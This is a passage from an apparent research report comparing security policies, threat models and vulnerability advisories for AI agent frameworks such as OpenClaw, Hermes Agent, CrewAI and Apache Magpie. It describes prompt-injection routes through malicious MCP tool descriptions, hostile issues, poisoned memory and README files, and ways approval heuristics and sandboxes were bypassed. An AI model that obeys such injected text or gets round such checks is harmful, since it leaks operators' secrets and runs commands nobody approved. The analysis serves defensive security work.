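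The statement and the exclusions in SECURITY.md mostly serve different purposes, though they seem to contradict each other. On the trust site, the statement introduces a list of what the programme will examine, including the phone apps, ClawHub, third-party plugins and the maintainers' own procedures. The maintainers use SECURITY.md to decide which reports count, as the November threat-model page confirms, so they can study the risk from plugins while declining a report that an installed plugin read a file.

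The wording can still mislead people. OpenClaw also uses the trust site to explain how to report a vulnerability and to promise a first response to critical reports within 24 hours, but the site does not list the exclusions. A researcher who starts there could reasonably expect the maintainers to accept a report about prompt injection alone.

Other disagreements are about how the software behaves, and a difference in purpose cannot explain them. According to the trust site, OpenClaw by default runs only commands on an approved list without asking the user, and asks about the rest. According to the September documentation, it runs commands on the host without asking. According to the site, operators should check that command execution is not set to "full" unless they intend it, but "full" is the default in the later documentation. The site is probably out of date. An operator who relied on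 it would expect a misled agent to ask before running an unfamiliar command, but by default it would not ask.

The documents are also inconsistent about sessions. The trust site lists conversation isolation as a secure default, and its threat model draws a trust boundary around sessions. According to the September documentation, however, agents can read across sessions by default, and a session identifier does not control access. Separate contexts may still keep conversations from mixing by accident, but readers would expect a "trust boundary" to provide more protection.

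The threat lists also differ, although both versions are labelled 1.0-draft. The documentation's version has 22 threats as of 27 November, three of them critical, while the other has 37. Only the longer list has separate entries for memory poisoning through prompt injection, manipulation of approval prompts and command injection through MCP servers. The maintainers may have merged some entries, but the lack of a separate entry for memory poisoning is still unfortunate, because the policy's assumption about trusted files is also weakest for memory.

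### Hermes Agent's single boundary against the model

Nous Research revised its policy around the same time, and the newer version is much more explicit about which controls matter. A copy of the *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) dated 18 April asked researchers to name the exact file and lines affected, giving the file that handles approval prompts as an example. By June, Nawi had praised the policy in *Running Hermes Agent in the Cloud Safely* as "unusually clear" about which protections the project depends on.

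The later version of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, mirrored in July 2026, replaces that example with a placeholder. The maintainers also ask reporters to state which trust boundary the attack crosses, and they close reports that only show a way around the approval check. The old example suggests that they expected reports about the approval code, but it is weak evidence of what they would have accepted in April.

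The later policy describes Hermes Agent's layers of protection as "not equally load-bearing". Under this policy, only the operating system counts as a boundary against a hostile model. Approval prompts, filters that hide passwords in output, scanners for suspicious patterns and lists of permitted tools run inside the agent's process, and Nous Research calls them heuristics. They judge text that an attacker may have influenced. There are also endless ways to write the same destructive command in a shell, so a list of forbidden patterns will always be incomplete.

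Nous Research describes two ways to use the operating system as a boundary:

- Terminal isolation runs shell commands and file operations in a container, a cloud sandbox or on a remote machine. The rest of the agent stays where it was, including plugins, skills, local MCP servers and the tool that runs scripts.
- Whole-process isolation puts the entire agent inside a sandbox, so every part of it is subject to the same limits on files and network access.

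If a hostile issue leads the agent to delete a directory with a shell command, terminal isolation keeps the damage inside the container. It does not contain a deletion made through the script tool, because the script runs on the host. Whole-process isolation contains the damage in both cases, but it cannot protect files the operator has made available inside the sandbox.

Nous Research supports only whole-process isolation when Hermes Agent reads content the operator does not control, such as web pages or incoming email. But by default, Hermes Agent runs commands directly on the host, so an operator who keeps the default and asks it to summarise a public issue is using an unsupported configuration. Reading the web and email is a large part of what people want from an assistant, so many operators will probably run it this way without knowing that the policy advises against it.

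Nous Research makes firmer commitments about who can reach the agent. Network-facing connections must not work until the operator sets a list of permitted callers, and any code that lets callers in without one counts as a vulnerability. The agent trusts all callers on the list equally. Session identifiers are only for routing, as in OpenClaw, and the agent must check each caller's authorization separately.

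Operators are also responsible for reviewing skills and plugins. For a skill, this means reading its code as well as its description, since the code can run as soon as the skill loads. Nous Research regards harm from a malicious skill as the expected result of failing to review it, but accepts reports of bugs that hide from operators what they are installing. This arrangement is reasonable for programmers, but operators who cannot read Python have no practical way to review the code.

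The policy states that "out of scope" problems can still be worth reporting. Researchers can propose improvements to the heuristics in public, as ordinary issues or code changes. This clarification makes the term less ambiguous, but these fixes do not receive advisories, so operators who rely on approval prompts get no formal warning when someone finds a way around them.

### The eight layers in Hermes Agent's user guide

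The user guide gives a more generous account of the same controls. Nous Research's *Security*, as of 25 November 2026, promises to cover "every security boundary" and lists eight layers:

1. authorization of users
2. approval of dangerous commands
3. limits on writing files
4. container isolation
5. filtering of the credentials passed to MCP servers
6. scanning of project files for prompt injection
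7. isolation between sessions
8. checks on the working directory supplied with a command.

Only user authorization and container isolation clearly match the boundaries in the July policy. The policy calls approval a heuristic, and that description also fits a scanner for prompt injection. It says that filtering credentials reduces casual theft, but doesn't claim that this contains an attacker. In the guide, Nous Research calls the limits on writing files "not a hard boundary", because a shell command can overwrite a file that the file tool is blocked from changing.

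The guide's summary describes command approval as having a human in the loop, but in the default mode the operator often isn't consulted. When a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, a second model assesses the risk. It approves commands it rates as safe, refuses those it rates as dangerous, and refers only uncertain cases to the operator. This should reduce approval fatigue, but an attacker may be able to get a dangerous command approved by misleading the two models, without anyone reviewing it.

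The guide and the policy also give different advice for production use. In the guide, Nous Research recommends running terminal commands in a container or cloud sandbox and says that dangerous commands then need no approval. The software skips those checks because it treats the container as the boundary. In the July policy, however, the supported choice for production is whole-process isolation, because terminal isolation leaves plugins and local MCP servers outside the container. Unless Nous Research has changed the policy since July, operators who follow the guide could have less protection than the policy requires.

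This inconsistency could also affect how Nous Research handles reports. It accepts reports that the software behaves contrary to its own documentation, so a researcher who got past the approval check could point out that the guide introduces approval as a security boundary. Nous Research would probably still reject the report because it explicitly excludes heuristics, but the argument would have some basis in the maintainers' own words.

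### OpenCode's permission prompts

OpenCode's *Security*, in a copy from February 2026 or earlier, states that OpenCode does not sandbox the agent. It describes the permission system as "a UX feature" that helps users stay aware of what the agent is doing, and it tells users who need real isolation to run OpenCode in a container or virtual machine. Because the permission system is not a sandbox, sandbox escapes are out of scope.

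Nous Research also does not treat approval prompts as a boundary, but it accepts reports of escapes from the isolation methods it supports. OpenCode provides no isolation of its own. The position is honest, but a user who clicks "deny" will expect the command not to run. If a flaw let it run anyway, the maintainers could treat this as an ordinary bug under this policy.

OpenCode also has an optional server mode, which is off by default. If the user enables it without setting a password, the server displays a warning and accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. OpenCode makes the user responsible for securing the server. Hermes Agent, by contrast, requires a network-facing connection to refuse all work until the operator has named the permitted callers.

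The maintainers describe the agent's powers, including running commands, changing files and accessing the web, but do not say which attackers might exploit them. This makes the policy easy to follow but hard to use for planning. Users can learn from it that isolation requires a container, but not that a hostile repository or web page might be a reason to want isolation.

A later, undated copy of OpenCode's security policy keeps the same wording about sandboxing and the server. It mainly adds a ban on AI-generated security reports. Anyone who submits one is automatically excluded from the project, because the maintainers receive more than they can review. OpenClaw responded to the same problem by asking for more evidence, so people can still submit valid findings made with an AI tool.

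### The three agents compared

The answers for OpenClaw come from its March 2026 policy and its September documentation. Those for Hermes Agent come from the July copy of its policy, and those for OpenCode come from the February copy of its policy and the later copy.

| Question | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attackers do the maintainers name? | People who message the agent, and authors of hostile content or skills | Callers without permission, and anyone who can influence the model through content | None in particular |
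| What do they trust? | The operator or team, the host, settings, memory files and installed plugins, but not the model | The operator, permitted callers, and skills and plugins the operator has reviewed, but not the model | The user's choices about what to run and connect |
| Which mechanisms count as boundaries? | Authentication, tool policy and the sandbox; approvals restrain the model but do not separate users | Operating-system isolation against the model, and caller lists against outsiders | No boundary around the agent unless the user adds a container or virtual machine |
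| Who must enforce them? | OpenClaw checks senders; the operator switches on the sandbox and approvals | Hermes Agent checks callers; the operator chooses the isolation and reviews extensions | The user, including for the optional server |
| Which reports do they refuse, and why? | Prompt injection alone, harm from installed plugins, and attacks between users of one gateway, because no boundary has failed | Prompt injection alone, ways around heuristics, and harm from third-party skills, because these are not boundaries | Sandbox escapes, because there is no sandbox; AI-generated reports, because of the workload |

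## Which gaps recur across policies

Companies that sell AI products disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 such companies. More than a third had no public way to report a vulnerability, and fewer than a fifth mentioned AI risks. The study does not cover open-source frameworks, so its percentages do not transfer directly to a project like OpenClaw. But open-source maintainers disagree in much the same way, which helps explain what the frameworks' own documents leave out.

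### How 264 companies treat AI vulnerabilities

Piao and colleagues took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories. They looked for each company's policy in security.txt files (a standard way for websites to publish security contacts), on the main bug-bounty platforms and through web searches, and then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policies or contact notices. They found no reporting channel for the remaining 96 companies, 36% of the sample. A few of these may have had one, but other researchers would probably have missed it too.

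Only 48 companies, or 18%, explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The team divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two authors independently coded a random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.816. One author then coded the rest. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the vulnerabilities they named.

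| Vulnerability named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

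The 71% for prompt injection covers only the policies that mention it, and at most 14 of the 264 companies have such a policy. At most ten companies, about 4% of the sample, explicitly accept reports of prompt injection.

Companies were most willing to accept a vulnerability when they defined it by the security goal it breaks, such as control over who can read data, with 91% of the 32 such mentions in scope. The same leak could therefore be accepted as unauthorised access to data or refused as prompt injection, depending on how the researcher described it. LangChain and OpenClaw also consider more than the label, but they are stricter because they require a flaw in the code or a bypassed control as well as a bad result.

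Eight companies justified their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven by saying the model was behaving as expected. Five cited results that researchers could not reproduce, four cited low risk, and two said they could not fix the problem directly. Google excluded jailbreaking partly because it only "impacts a user's own session", according to wording Piao and colleagues collected in 2025. That reason applies when the user wrote the prompt, but not to indirect prompt injection.

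Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- 46 proactive companies (17%) clarify how they handle AI reports. Nine of these actively encourage such reports, 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight offer a separate, unpaid channel.
- 115 silent companies (44%) accept vulnerability reports but have not updated their own policies to cover AI.
- 103 restrictive companies (39%) refuse AI reports or have no channel at all.

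"Restrictive" is a harsh name for the last group, because 96 of its members had no reporting channel and only seven refused AI reports. The groups are also approximate, since those seven and the 46 proactive companies add up to 53, while the study counts only 48 companies as mentioning AI.

The team then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and with papers from four security conferences. They report 260 papers in their summary but 359 in their account of the method. Toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of the incidents. The categories closest to what the policies cover, attacks on AI systems and a lack of capability or robustness, made up 29%. The database has incidents from as early as 2012, but none of the policies mentioned AI until December 2018, when Tripadvisor's excluded the company's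 AI product.

This comparison is poor evidence about attacks on agents. The database relies on press reports and public submissions, so a data leak that a company quietly fixes will not appear in it. The incidents also end in December 2024, before ready-made agents such as OpenClaw came into wide use.

The percentages would probably look different for open-source frameworks. A company that hosts its own product can often fix a flaw directly, while a framework's maintainers have to publish a new version and rely on users to install it. Hallucinations and harmful output also matter more to companies that supply models than to those who publish a library. The preference for defining vulnerabilities by their effect on security applies best to frameworks, partly because it comes from ordinary software security. A few companies in the study, including LangChain, Microsoft and Hugging Face, maintain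 agent frameworks.

### CrewAI, LlamaIndex and smolagents

CrewAI is a library for building teams of cooperating agents. LlamaIndex connects models to documents and other data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, makes the third library, smolagents, whose agents write their actions as Python code.

CrewAI's policy page, as of 27 November 2026, covers reporting procedure in much more detail than threats. CrewAI promises an acknowledgement within two business days, a substantive answer within ten, and a CVE for confirmed vulnerabilities in the products it distributes. The only AI-specific exclusion covers generic findings that "the LLM can be jailbroken" without a defect in CrewAI itself. CrewAI's earlier policy, in a copy from February 2026 or before, had no AI-specific rule. Neither version names an attacker or a control that an attack would have to bypass.

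CrewAI does describe an attacker, but in its documentation for developers. In CrewAI's *MCP Security Considerations*, as of July 2026, the attacker is the operator of a malicious MCP server. The danger begins before the agent uses any of the server's tools:

1. The agent connects and asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns names and descriptions, into which its operator has written instructions for the model.
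3. The framework adds the descriptions to the model's context, often to the system prompt.
4. The model may follow them, even if the agent never calls a tool from that server.

CrewAI advises developers to connect only to servers they fully trust. This advice addresses the attack CrewAI describes but not the hostile issue report, because even if the company that runs the issue tracker is trustworthy, its server will still return whatever a stranger wrote.

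LlamaIndex's security policy, as archived in March 2025, was mostly a list of packages that qualified for bounties. It was nearly identical to LangChain's 2024 rules and likewise offered no bounties for experimental code or for community tools, whose security it left to developers. The maintainers named no attacker and did not mention prompt injection. A hostile document would have been an obvious threat to include, since the library's main purpose is to supply documents to a model.

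Hugging Face's guidance is a tutorial on running code safely, so it covers controls in more detail. A July 2025 copy of an early version of *Secure code execution* explains that smolagents by default runs the model's code in the user's own environment, through a special Python interpreter. The interpreter permits only imports the user has listed, caps the number of operations, and refuses any operation the maintainers have not defined. Hugging Face warned that this was "not watertight". For example, an agent allowed to use an image library could fill the disk with thousands of saved pictures. Users who wanted more protection could run the code in a remote sandbox, but at that time this did not support multiple agents working together.

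The early tutorial attributes the danger to a model trained to do harm, and describes it as unlikely if users choose the model themselves. But choosing a reputable model does not remove the risk, because the agent in the tutorial's example can visit web pages, and a well-behaved model that reads a hostile page can also write harmful code.

Hugging Face later became firmer about isolation. Its *smolagents documentation* for version 1.13.0 describes isolating the code from the local environment as "the only way" to run it securely. In an August 2025 copy of the tutorial, Hugging Face added that no solution would be completely safe. By June 2026, *smolagents* listed four supported sandboxes and let agents use tools from any MCP server.

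Some policies are little more than a contact notice. A mirrored copy of OpenAI's policy for Codex is 13 lines long and directs researchers to the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd. It doesn't state any assumptions about hostile text, so readers have to look for those in other documents.

### Apache Magpie's 36 promises

Apache Magpie is a set of skills and tools that maintainers of open-source projects run inside an existing agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. They use it to sort incoming reports, review proposed code and prepare releases. Strangers can send reports, and some reports describe vulnerabilities that are still secret, so the same agent reads both text from strangers and confidential material.

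The 5 November version of Apache Magpie's threat model (2026) lists eight adversaries, including a malicious reporter, a careless insider, a hostile repository and a compromised dependency. Another is the "steered agent", a model that has read hostile text and tries to follow its instructions.

The maintainers list 36 properties that Magpie provides and 17 that it does not. For each property it provides, they give the conditions under which it holds, the symptom of a violation, and a severity. For example, they promise that Magpie waits for the operator's confirmation before every action that changes something, if confirmation prompts are on. Among the disclaimers, they also warn about "false friends", features that users might mistake for stronger protection. One is the component that inspects some commands before they run, which they call "a policy check, not containment" because it does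 not stop a command that reads private keys.

Triagers then check, in order, whether the component and configuration are supported, whether the model covers the attacker, whether a disclaimer applies, and whether the report shows a broken promise. A report that fits nowhere is a "model gap", which the maintainers escalate and resolve by revising the threat model. Magpie's maintainers have thus agreed in advance to treat an attack they never considered as a problem with their document, whereas under most policies the researcher has to argue against the exclusions.

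The maintainers tested a draft on about 40 items from the project's history, including past issues and code-scanning alerts. Three of the draft's claims would have led triagers to close reports of problems that the project had in fact fixed, so the maintainers narrowed those claims.

The hostile issue's classification under these rules depends on what the agent leaks. Publishing confidential content from the private tracker before the official advisory breaks one of Magpie's promises and is rated critical. In the test on past reports, the maintainers classed earlier leaks of embargoed information this way. But they disclaim protection against a targeted attacker who knows that a secret is stored in the project's files.

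The part of the model that covers security reports also lists five assumptions. If one fails, the maintainers consider the protections that rely on it invalid and commit to a new audit. They assume that:

- the person reviewing the agent's work is competent and acts in good faith;
- the runtime enforces the file sandbox, whatever the agent does;
- the private tracker controls who can read it;
- the sandbox keeps the agent away from stored credentials;
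- the services that issue CVEs and archive mailing lists are authentic.

The first assumption is the most fragile. Magpie's maintainers recognise that a reviewer who approves everything turns a supervised agent into an autonomous one, which they do not support. But no mechanism detects such a reviewer, or an operator who has switched off the prompts. The audit will happen only if somebody notices the failure and reports it. The maintainers also commit to a quarterly adversarial exercise, but list its lack of a schedule as a known gap.

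Even this thorough document is inconsistent about when its redaction tool runs. In the older part, the maintainers rely on the tool to process untrusted text every time a skill reads it, but in the newer part they say that only messages from private mailing lists go through it. The tool is meant to replace personal information, so it would probably do little against injected instructions either way.

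### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a separate product from its Agent Framework. It adds a layer around agents that checks their actions against written policies, verifies the identity of other agents, limits what code can do and monitors for failures. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* defines four trust boundaries, which separate an agent from the people who direct it, from other agents, from its tools, and from the systems that build and release software. It names poisoned memory as a threat, and also discusses forged messages between agents and delegation that gives another agent too much power.

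Microsoft organises the document by the toolkit's components. For prompt injection, it lists policy checks and approvals under one component, containment under another, and alerts about unusual behaviour under a third. Readers can see which component addresses a threat, but not exactly what each component guarantees. Magpie's maintainers state exactly what each of their promises guarantees. They also say which components block an action when they break down (fail closed) and which let it through (fail open).

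The difference matters most for messages between agents. Microsoft's toolkit gives each agent a cryptographic identity, so a recipient can confirm which agent sent a message. But if a hostile issue misleads one agent into asking another to read a private file, the request will still have a valid signature. Microsoft also limits delegation and lowers an agent's trust score after bad behaviour, which could reduce the damage. It acknowledges a remaining risk, because the toolkit governs tool calls but not the documents and context that agents read and pass on.

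Microsoft is most specific about how the whole layer can fail. If a developer loads no policies, the default is to allow every action, so a developer who only imports the toolkit may wrongly believe that agents are under control. A tool registered under an unexpected name can also escape a rule that refers to its usual name. Microsoft credits these findings to outside testing by Periculo. The company provides commands for checking whether enforcement is active, and recommends a strict mode in production that denies anything no rule permits. Magpie's maintainers have no equivalent check for an operator who has turned off confirmation prompts.

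### Five gaps, and how often they occur

The table compares documents for only three frameworks (CrewAI, LlamaIndex and smolagents), which is too few to show how common a gap is. The LlamaIndex policy and the smolagents tutorial may also be out of date. The table is more useful as a list of gaps to look for.

| Topic | CrewAI (policy of November 2026 and MCP page of July 2026) | LlamaIndex (policy copied by March 2025) | smolagents (early tutorial and version 1.13.0) |
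|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Operator of a malicious MCP server | None | Someone who trains a model to do harm |
| Indirect prompt injection | In tool descriptions from a malicious server | Not mentioned | Not in the early tutorial |
| Third-party extensions | Use only trusted MCP servers | Community tools excluded from bounties | Not in the early tutorial |
| Stored memory | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not in the early tutorial |
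| Messages between agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only as a limit on the remote sandbox |
| Enforced boundary | None | None | Isolated execution, which the user must switch on |

None of the three projects addresses hostile text that arrives through a trustworthy channel. CrewAI comes closest, but the attacker it describes controls the server. Most people who could plant instructions in what an agent reads control only their own issue report, email or web page. LangChain's policy page has the same gap, because all its example attacks begin with the user.

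Stored memory is missing from all three as well. Magpie's maintainers give an example of why it needs separate treatment. A stranger submits a report containing hidden instructions, and a skill copies it into the project's private tracker. A week later, a different skill reads the tracker in a new conversation, where the instructions look like part of the project's own records. Magpie therefore treats the tracker's contents as untrusted on every read, even though the tracker is private. OpenClaw, by contrast, trusts its memory files because only a trusted person should be able to edit them.

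None of the three policies covers the risk in messages between agents, even though CrewAI's purpose is to let agents work together. For example, an agent that reads web pages may pass its conclusions to another agent that can send email. If the second agent trusts the message, whoever wrote the web page can influence the emails it sends, even though the agent that read the page cannot send email.

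Among smolagents, CrewAI and LlamaIndex, only smolagents names a control that works regardless of what the model does, and its default is the weaker interpreter. CrewAI advises choosing servers carefully, and LlamaIndex reminds developers that they are responsible for their tools. Both are precautions, with no enforced control for a researcher to bypass. Magpie's maintainers name several enforced controls but sometimes fail to distinguish them clearly from precautions. They promise that a project's custom settings cannot weaken the basic safety rules, but elsewhere they explain that the model applies this restriction when it interprets the settings and that no code enforces it.

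The last gap is that none of the three projects' documents in the table describes what happens when a control stops working, which can matter more than the control itself. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, recorded that CrewAI did not properly check whether Docker was still running. If it was not, CrewAI fell back to a weaker sandbox setting that allowed an attacker to run code. A developer who had tested the container once could reasonably have assumed that it was still running.

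### Defences that the policies leave out

A framework can also have defences that its policy doesn't mention. CrewAI had built a Docker sandbox, but neither its policy nor its MCP page mentions one. LlamaIndex has functions that restrict the code it runs, but its archived policy omits them. They appear in huntr's *run-llama / llama_index*, where a researcher reported a way around them in December 2025.

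Maintainers who don't mention prompt injection may still accept reports about it. Piao and colleagues classed the company behind the coding tool Cursor as silent on prompt injection, yet it had fixed a flaw that allowed arbitrary code execution through prompt injection. On LlamaIndex's huntr page, a January 2026 report of code execution through indirect prompt injection is marked as a duplicate, which shows that somebody had already reported the problem but not that the maintainers accepted it.

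A researcher can also treat a control as a security boundary even after its maintainers have said it is not secure. Hugging Face warned in its documentation for smolagents 1.13.0 that local execution was unsafe without isolation. The next release, 1.14.0, had a flaw that let code escape the local interpreter. *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, says the flaw "undermines the core security boundary" between untrusted code and the host.

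## What vulnerability advisories show

When maintainers publish an advisory, they normally accept that their code had a flaw. Advisories are therefore good evidence of which promised controls have failed, though they don't show whether anyone exploited the failure. They are much weaker evidence about attacks that a project declines to treat as vulnerabilities. OpenClaw has enough advisories to illustrate both points.

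### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, OpenClaw accumulated 470 advisories, about six a day. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides them into three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first wave. The remaining 247 came in March and early April, as more researchers began to examine the project.

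Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by attack surface, the interface through which an attacker reaches the system, and mapped these surfaces to six stages of an attack. They took five stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and added a sixth, context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that the model itself generates the request for the harmful action.

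| Attack surface | What this part of OpenClaw does | February snapshot (190) | April total (470) | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages between components | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Check who sent each chat message | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's tool calls into actions | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
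| Container boundary | Confines tools inside a sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Install and load extensions | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent context | Holds the text that the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | Connect the agent to its surroundings | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway and the messaging channels account for just over half of the advisories. The gateway also has the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. These flaws are especially damaging under OpenClaw's trust model, because a stranger who gets past the sender check gains much of the operator's access. OpenClaw's default settings are also strictest in this area, limiting who can reach the agent.

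The advisory counts measure separate repairs, not how dangerous the flaws are. OpenClaw has adapters for 15 chat platforms, and one mistake repeated in several adapters produces several advisories.

### Separate checks and repeated mistakes

Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of the flaws to two causes. Each part of OpenClaw treated its input as coming from a trusted operator, and each part handled trust separately, with no common check on requests passing between parts.

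The channel adapters show both habits. Thirteen of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot arose because adapters compared the operator's list of permitted senders with names that users can change, instead of the permanent identifiers that chat platforms assign. Developers made this choice separately for Telegram, Discord, Matrix and other services. For Telegram it was deliberate, and an automated test confirmed that matching by username worked. The maintainers' fix reversed the test's expected result, so it now confirms that OpenClaw blocks a message whose sender matches only by username.

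OpenClaw's command policy rested on the wrong assumption that a command's effect could be determined from its text. A shell may interpret the text differently, and the maintainers patched three unrelated examples of this between 22 and 24 February. The sandbox code passed its settings to Docker unchecked, on the assumption that only a trusted operator could have written them. To correct this, the maintainers added 691 lines and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the isolation had come from Docker's defaults and that OpenClaw had enforced none of it.

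Separate enforcement is most dangerous when flaws in different components combine. In one sequence that Suwansathit and colleagues reconstruct, one component accepted an address that the model supplied, another sent credentials to that address, and a third let anyone with credentials change the rules for approving commands. Together, these flaws allowed a tool call by the model to lead to commands running on the host. Each component's assumption was reasonable for an agent with only friendly users, and no component had access to the whole sequence.

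The detailed analysis of causes relies on the February counts. The study mostly gives totals for the 280 advisories added later, so it is less certain that the same causes explain them. The study also doesn't compare OpenClaw with other projects. Plenty of ordinary software checks trust piecemeal, and OpenClaw may be unusual mainly in how many people were searching it for flaws.

In a separate analysis of the source code, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found access control to be the largest problem. They collected all 602 advisories OpenClaw had published by 15 May and kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable code. Authorization bypass was the largest class, with 77 advisories, followed by path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted directory) with 31 and command injection with 30. Twelve of the 446 were critical in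 severity and 134 were high.

These are familiar kinds of flaw, but standard code-scanning tools mostly missed them. Zhang and colleagues tested two such tools on 217 advisories from April and May, and counted a success whenever a tool flagged anything in a file that the maintainers later fixed. Even by that generous measure, the tools caught only 22% and 14%. Rules written specially for OpenClaw raised the figures to 67% and 75%. But when the team ran these rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only 6 were real.

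### Why the totals disagree

The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), built by the security engineer Jerry Gamblin, lists 28 CVEs published up to 19 February. Some accounts say OpenClaw had "more than 100 CVEs" in February alone, a phrase from *Dangerous by Default*, an unsigned blog post that counts 104 vulnerabilities between 2 and 19 February. Most of these were advisories without a CVE.

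Maintainers can publish a GitHub advisory themselves, but an authorised organisation must assign a CVE identifier, which takes longer. Gooding (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that OpenClaw's advisory page listed 255 disclosures on 10 March. A day later, Gamblin's tracker had 81 CVEs, 46 of them published on 5 March. Roughly a third of the advisories therefore had a CVE by then.

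The security company VulnCheck had tried to close the gap by reserving 170 advisories for possible CVEs in a single request. It contacted two OpenClaw maintainers, and the one who answered wrote that GitHub's advisories were "fine at this stage, thanks". MITRE, which coordinates the CVE programme, objected that the reservation procedure was for individual vulnerabilities. VulnCheck has since handled some of the 170 individually. The vulnerability database GCVE has a VulnCheck record for CVE-2026-41404, a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31 that gave some users administrator rights.

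Gooding explains that most companies' scanning tools look for CVEs. If an advisory has no CVE identifier, a company could be running a vulnerable version of OpenClaw and get no warning, even though the advisory is public.

Other published totals follow still different rules. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, gives OpenClaw over 100 advisories but only "10+ published CVEs" in its first five months of wide use. The low figure may come from a mistake in Gamblin's tracker, where a heading gives 11 CVEs above a table of 81. The security company Corgea's list includes entries titled "Duplicate Advisory". None of these totals is a direct count of distinct flaws.

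Severity ratings also vary by source. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the flaws in their three-part sequence as individually moderate or high, but Gamblin's tracker lists the CVE for one of them with a score of 9.4 out of 10, which is critical.

### What the exclusion of prompt injection does to the record

Only 2.3% of the 470 advisories concern the agent's context, where prompt injection takes effect. Throughout this period, OpenClaw's policy excluded prompt injection that bypassed no other control, so the low share doesn't show that prompt injection is a minor problem for OpenClaw.

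If researchers had found another 300 ways to make the agent leak a private file through a tool it was allowed to use, none would have become an advisory under the policy, and the share would still be 11 of 470, or 2.3%. If the maintainers had published them all, it would have been 311 of 770, or 40%. The published share therefore can't show whether such attacks are rare or common.

The classification method lowers the share further. Suwansathit and colleagues classify an advisory by where the vulnerable operation occurs, so they would count a sandbox escape that starts with a hostile issue report under the container boundary. Command policy, tool dispatch and the container boundary together account for 185 advisories, or 39% of the total. These controls exist largely to limit what a misled model can do, so an attacker would probably exploit many of their flaws only after a successful prompt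 injection.

The few published prompt-injection advisories involve a defect the maintainers could fix in their own code. There is no such defect when an agent simply reads a hostile web page and obeys it. In two cases that received CVEs on 19 February, OpenClaw had copied outside text into the system prompt, where the model reads it as standing instructions. The text came from Slack channel descriptions in one case and from the name of the working folder in the other. The policy at the time excluded all prompt injection, so the maintainers were already applying the rule less strictly than they had written it.

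Another advisory describes a flaw that let one agent send a message into a different agent's session, where it looked like a request from the user. The maintainers now label such messages with their origin and keep them out of the record that feeds the agent's memory. The label helps only if it affects the model's behavior, while keeping the messages out of the record works whatever the model does.

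Excluding harm from installed plugins and skills probably has a similar effect on the 6% share for extensions. One of Suwansathit and colleagues' main examples of this risk is a malicious skill that posed as a finance tool and told users to install harmful software. They found it in an ordinary GitHub issue, since no advisory covered it.

Other projects' records include the kind of attack that OpenClaw leaves out. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, lists CVEs for two coding agents, Aider and Roo-Code, in which an attacker writes instructions into a repository's README file and the agent follows them. The list doesn't show whether the maintainers accepted these as flaws. But the same attack can have a CVE in one project and no public record in another, which makes comparisons between projects unreliable.

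Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, looked for OpenClaw's security problems outside the advisories. They kept 162 of more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 180 of 358 security-labelled GitHub issues, all describing a concrete concern. They matched these to standard types of software weakness and again found many access-control failures, along with exposed data, injection and unsafe execution.

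Some of what Akhond and colleagues found could never have become an advisory. In one case, which they reconstructed from a Reddit post, a user asks the agent to debug a project. The agent searches the configuration files, reads the passwords stored there and may repeat them in its answer. This involves no attacker and no bypassed control, but the passwords can still end up in a chat log or with the company that hosts the model.

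Their data do not measure how common prompt injection is. Reddit users describe worries as well as incidents, and the researchers did not check whether each weakness was exploitable. The standard list of weakness types also has no good category for indirect prompt injection, so the researchers had to add a separate layer of analysis for failures specific to agents.

### LangChain and LangGraph

LangChain's bounty rules now accept prompt injection only when it exploits a flaw in the framework's code. A vulnerability from December 2025 fits that description. LangChain's core library can save its objects as text and load them later, using a reserved marker to distinguish them from ordinary data. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the library failed to neutralise this marker in user-supplied data and treated that data as a genuine LangChain object when loading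 it.

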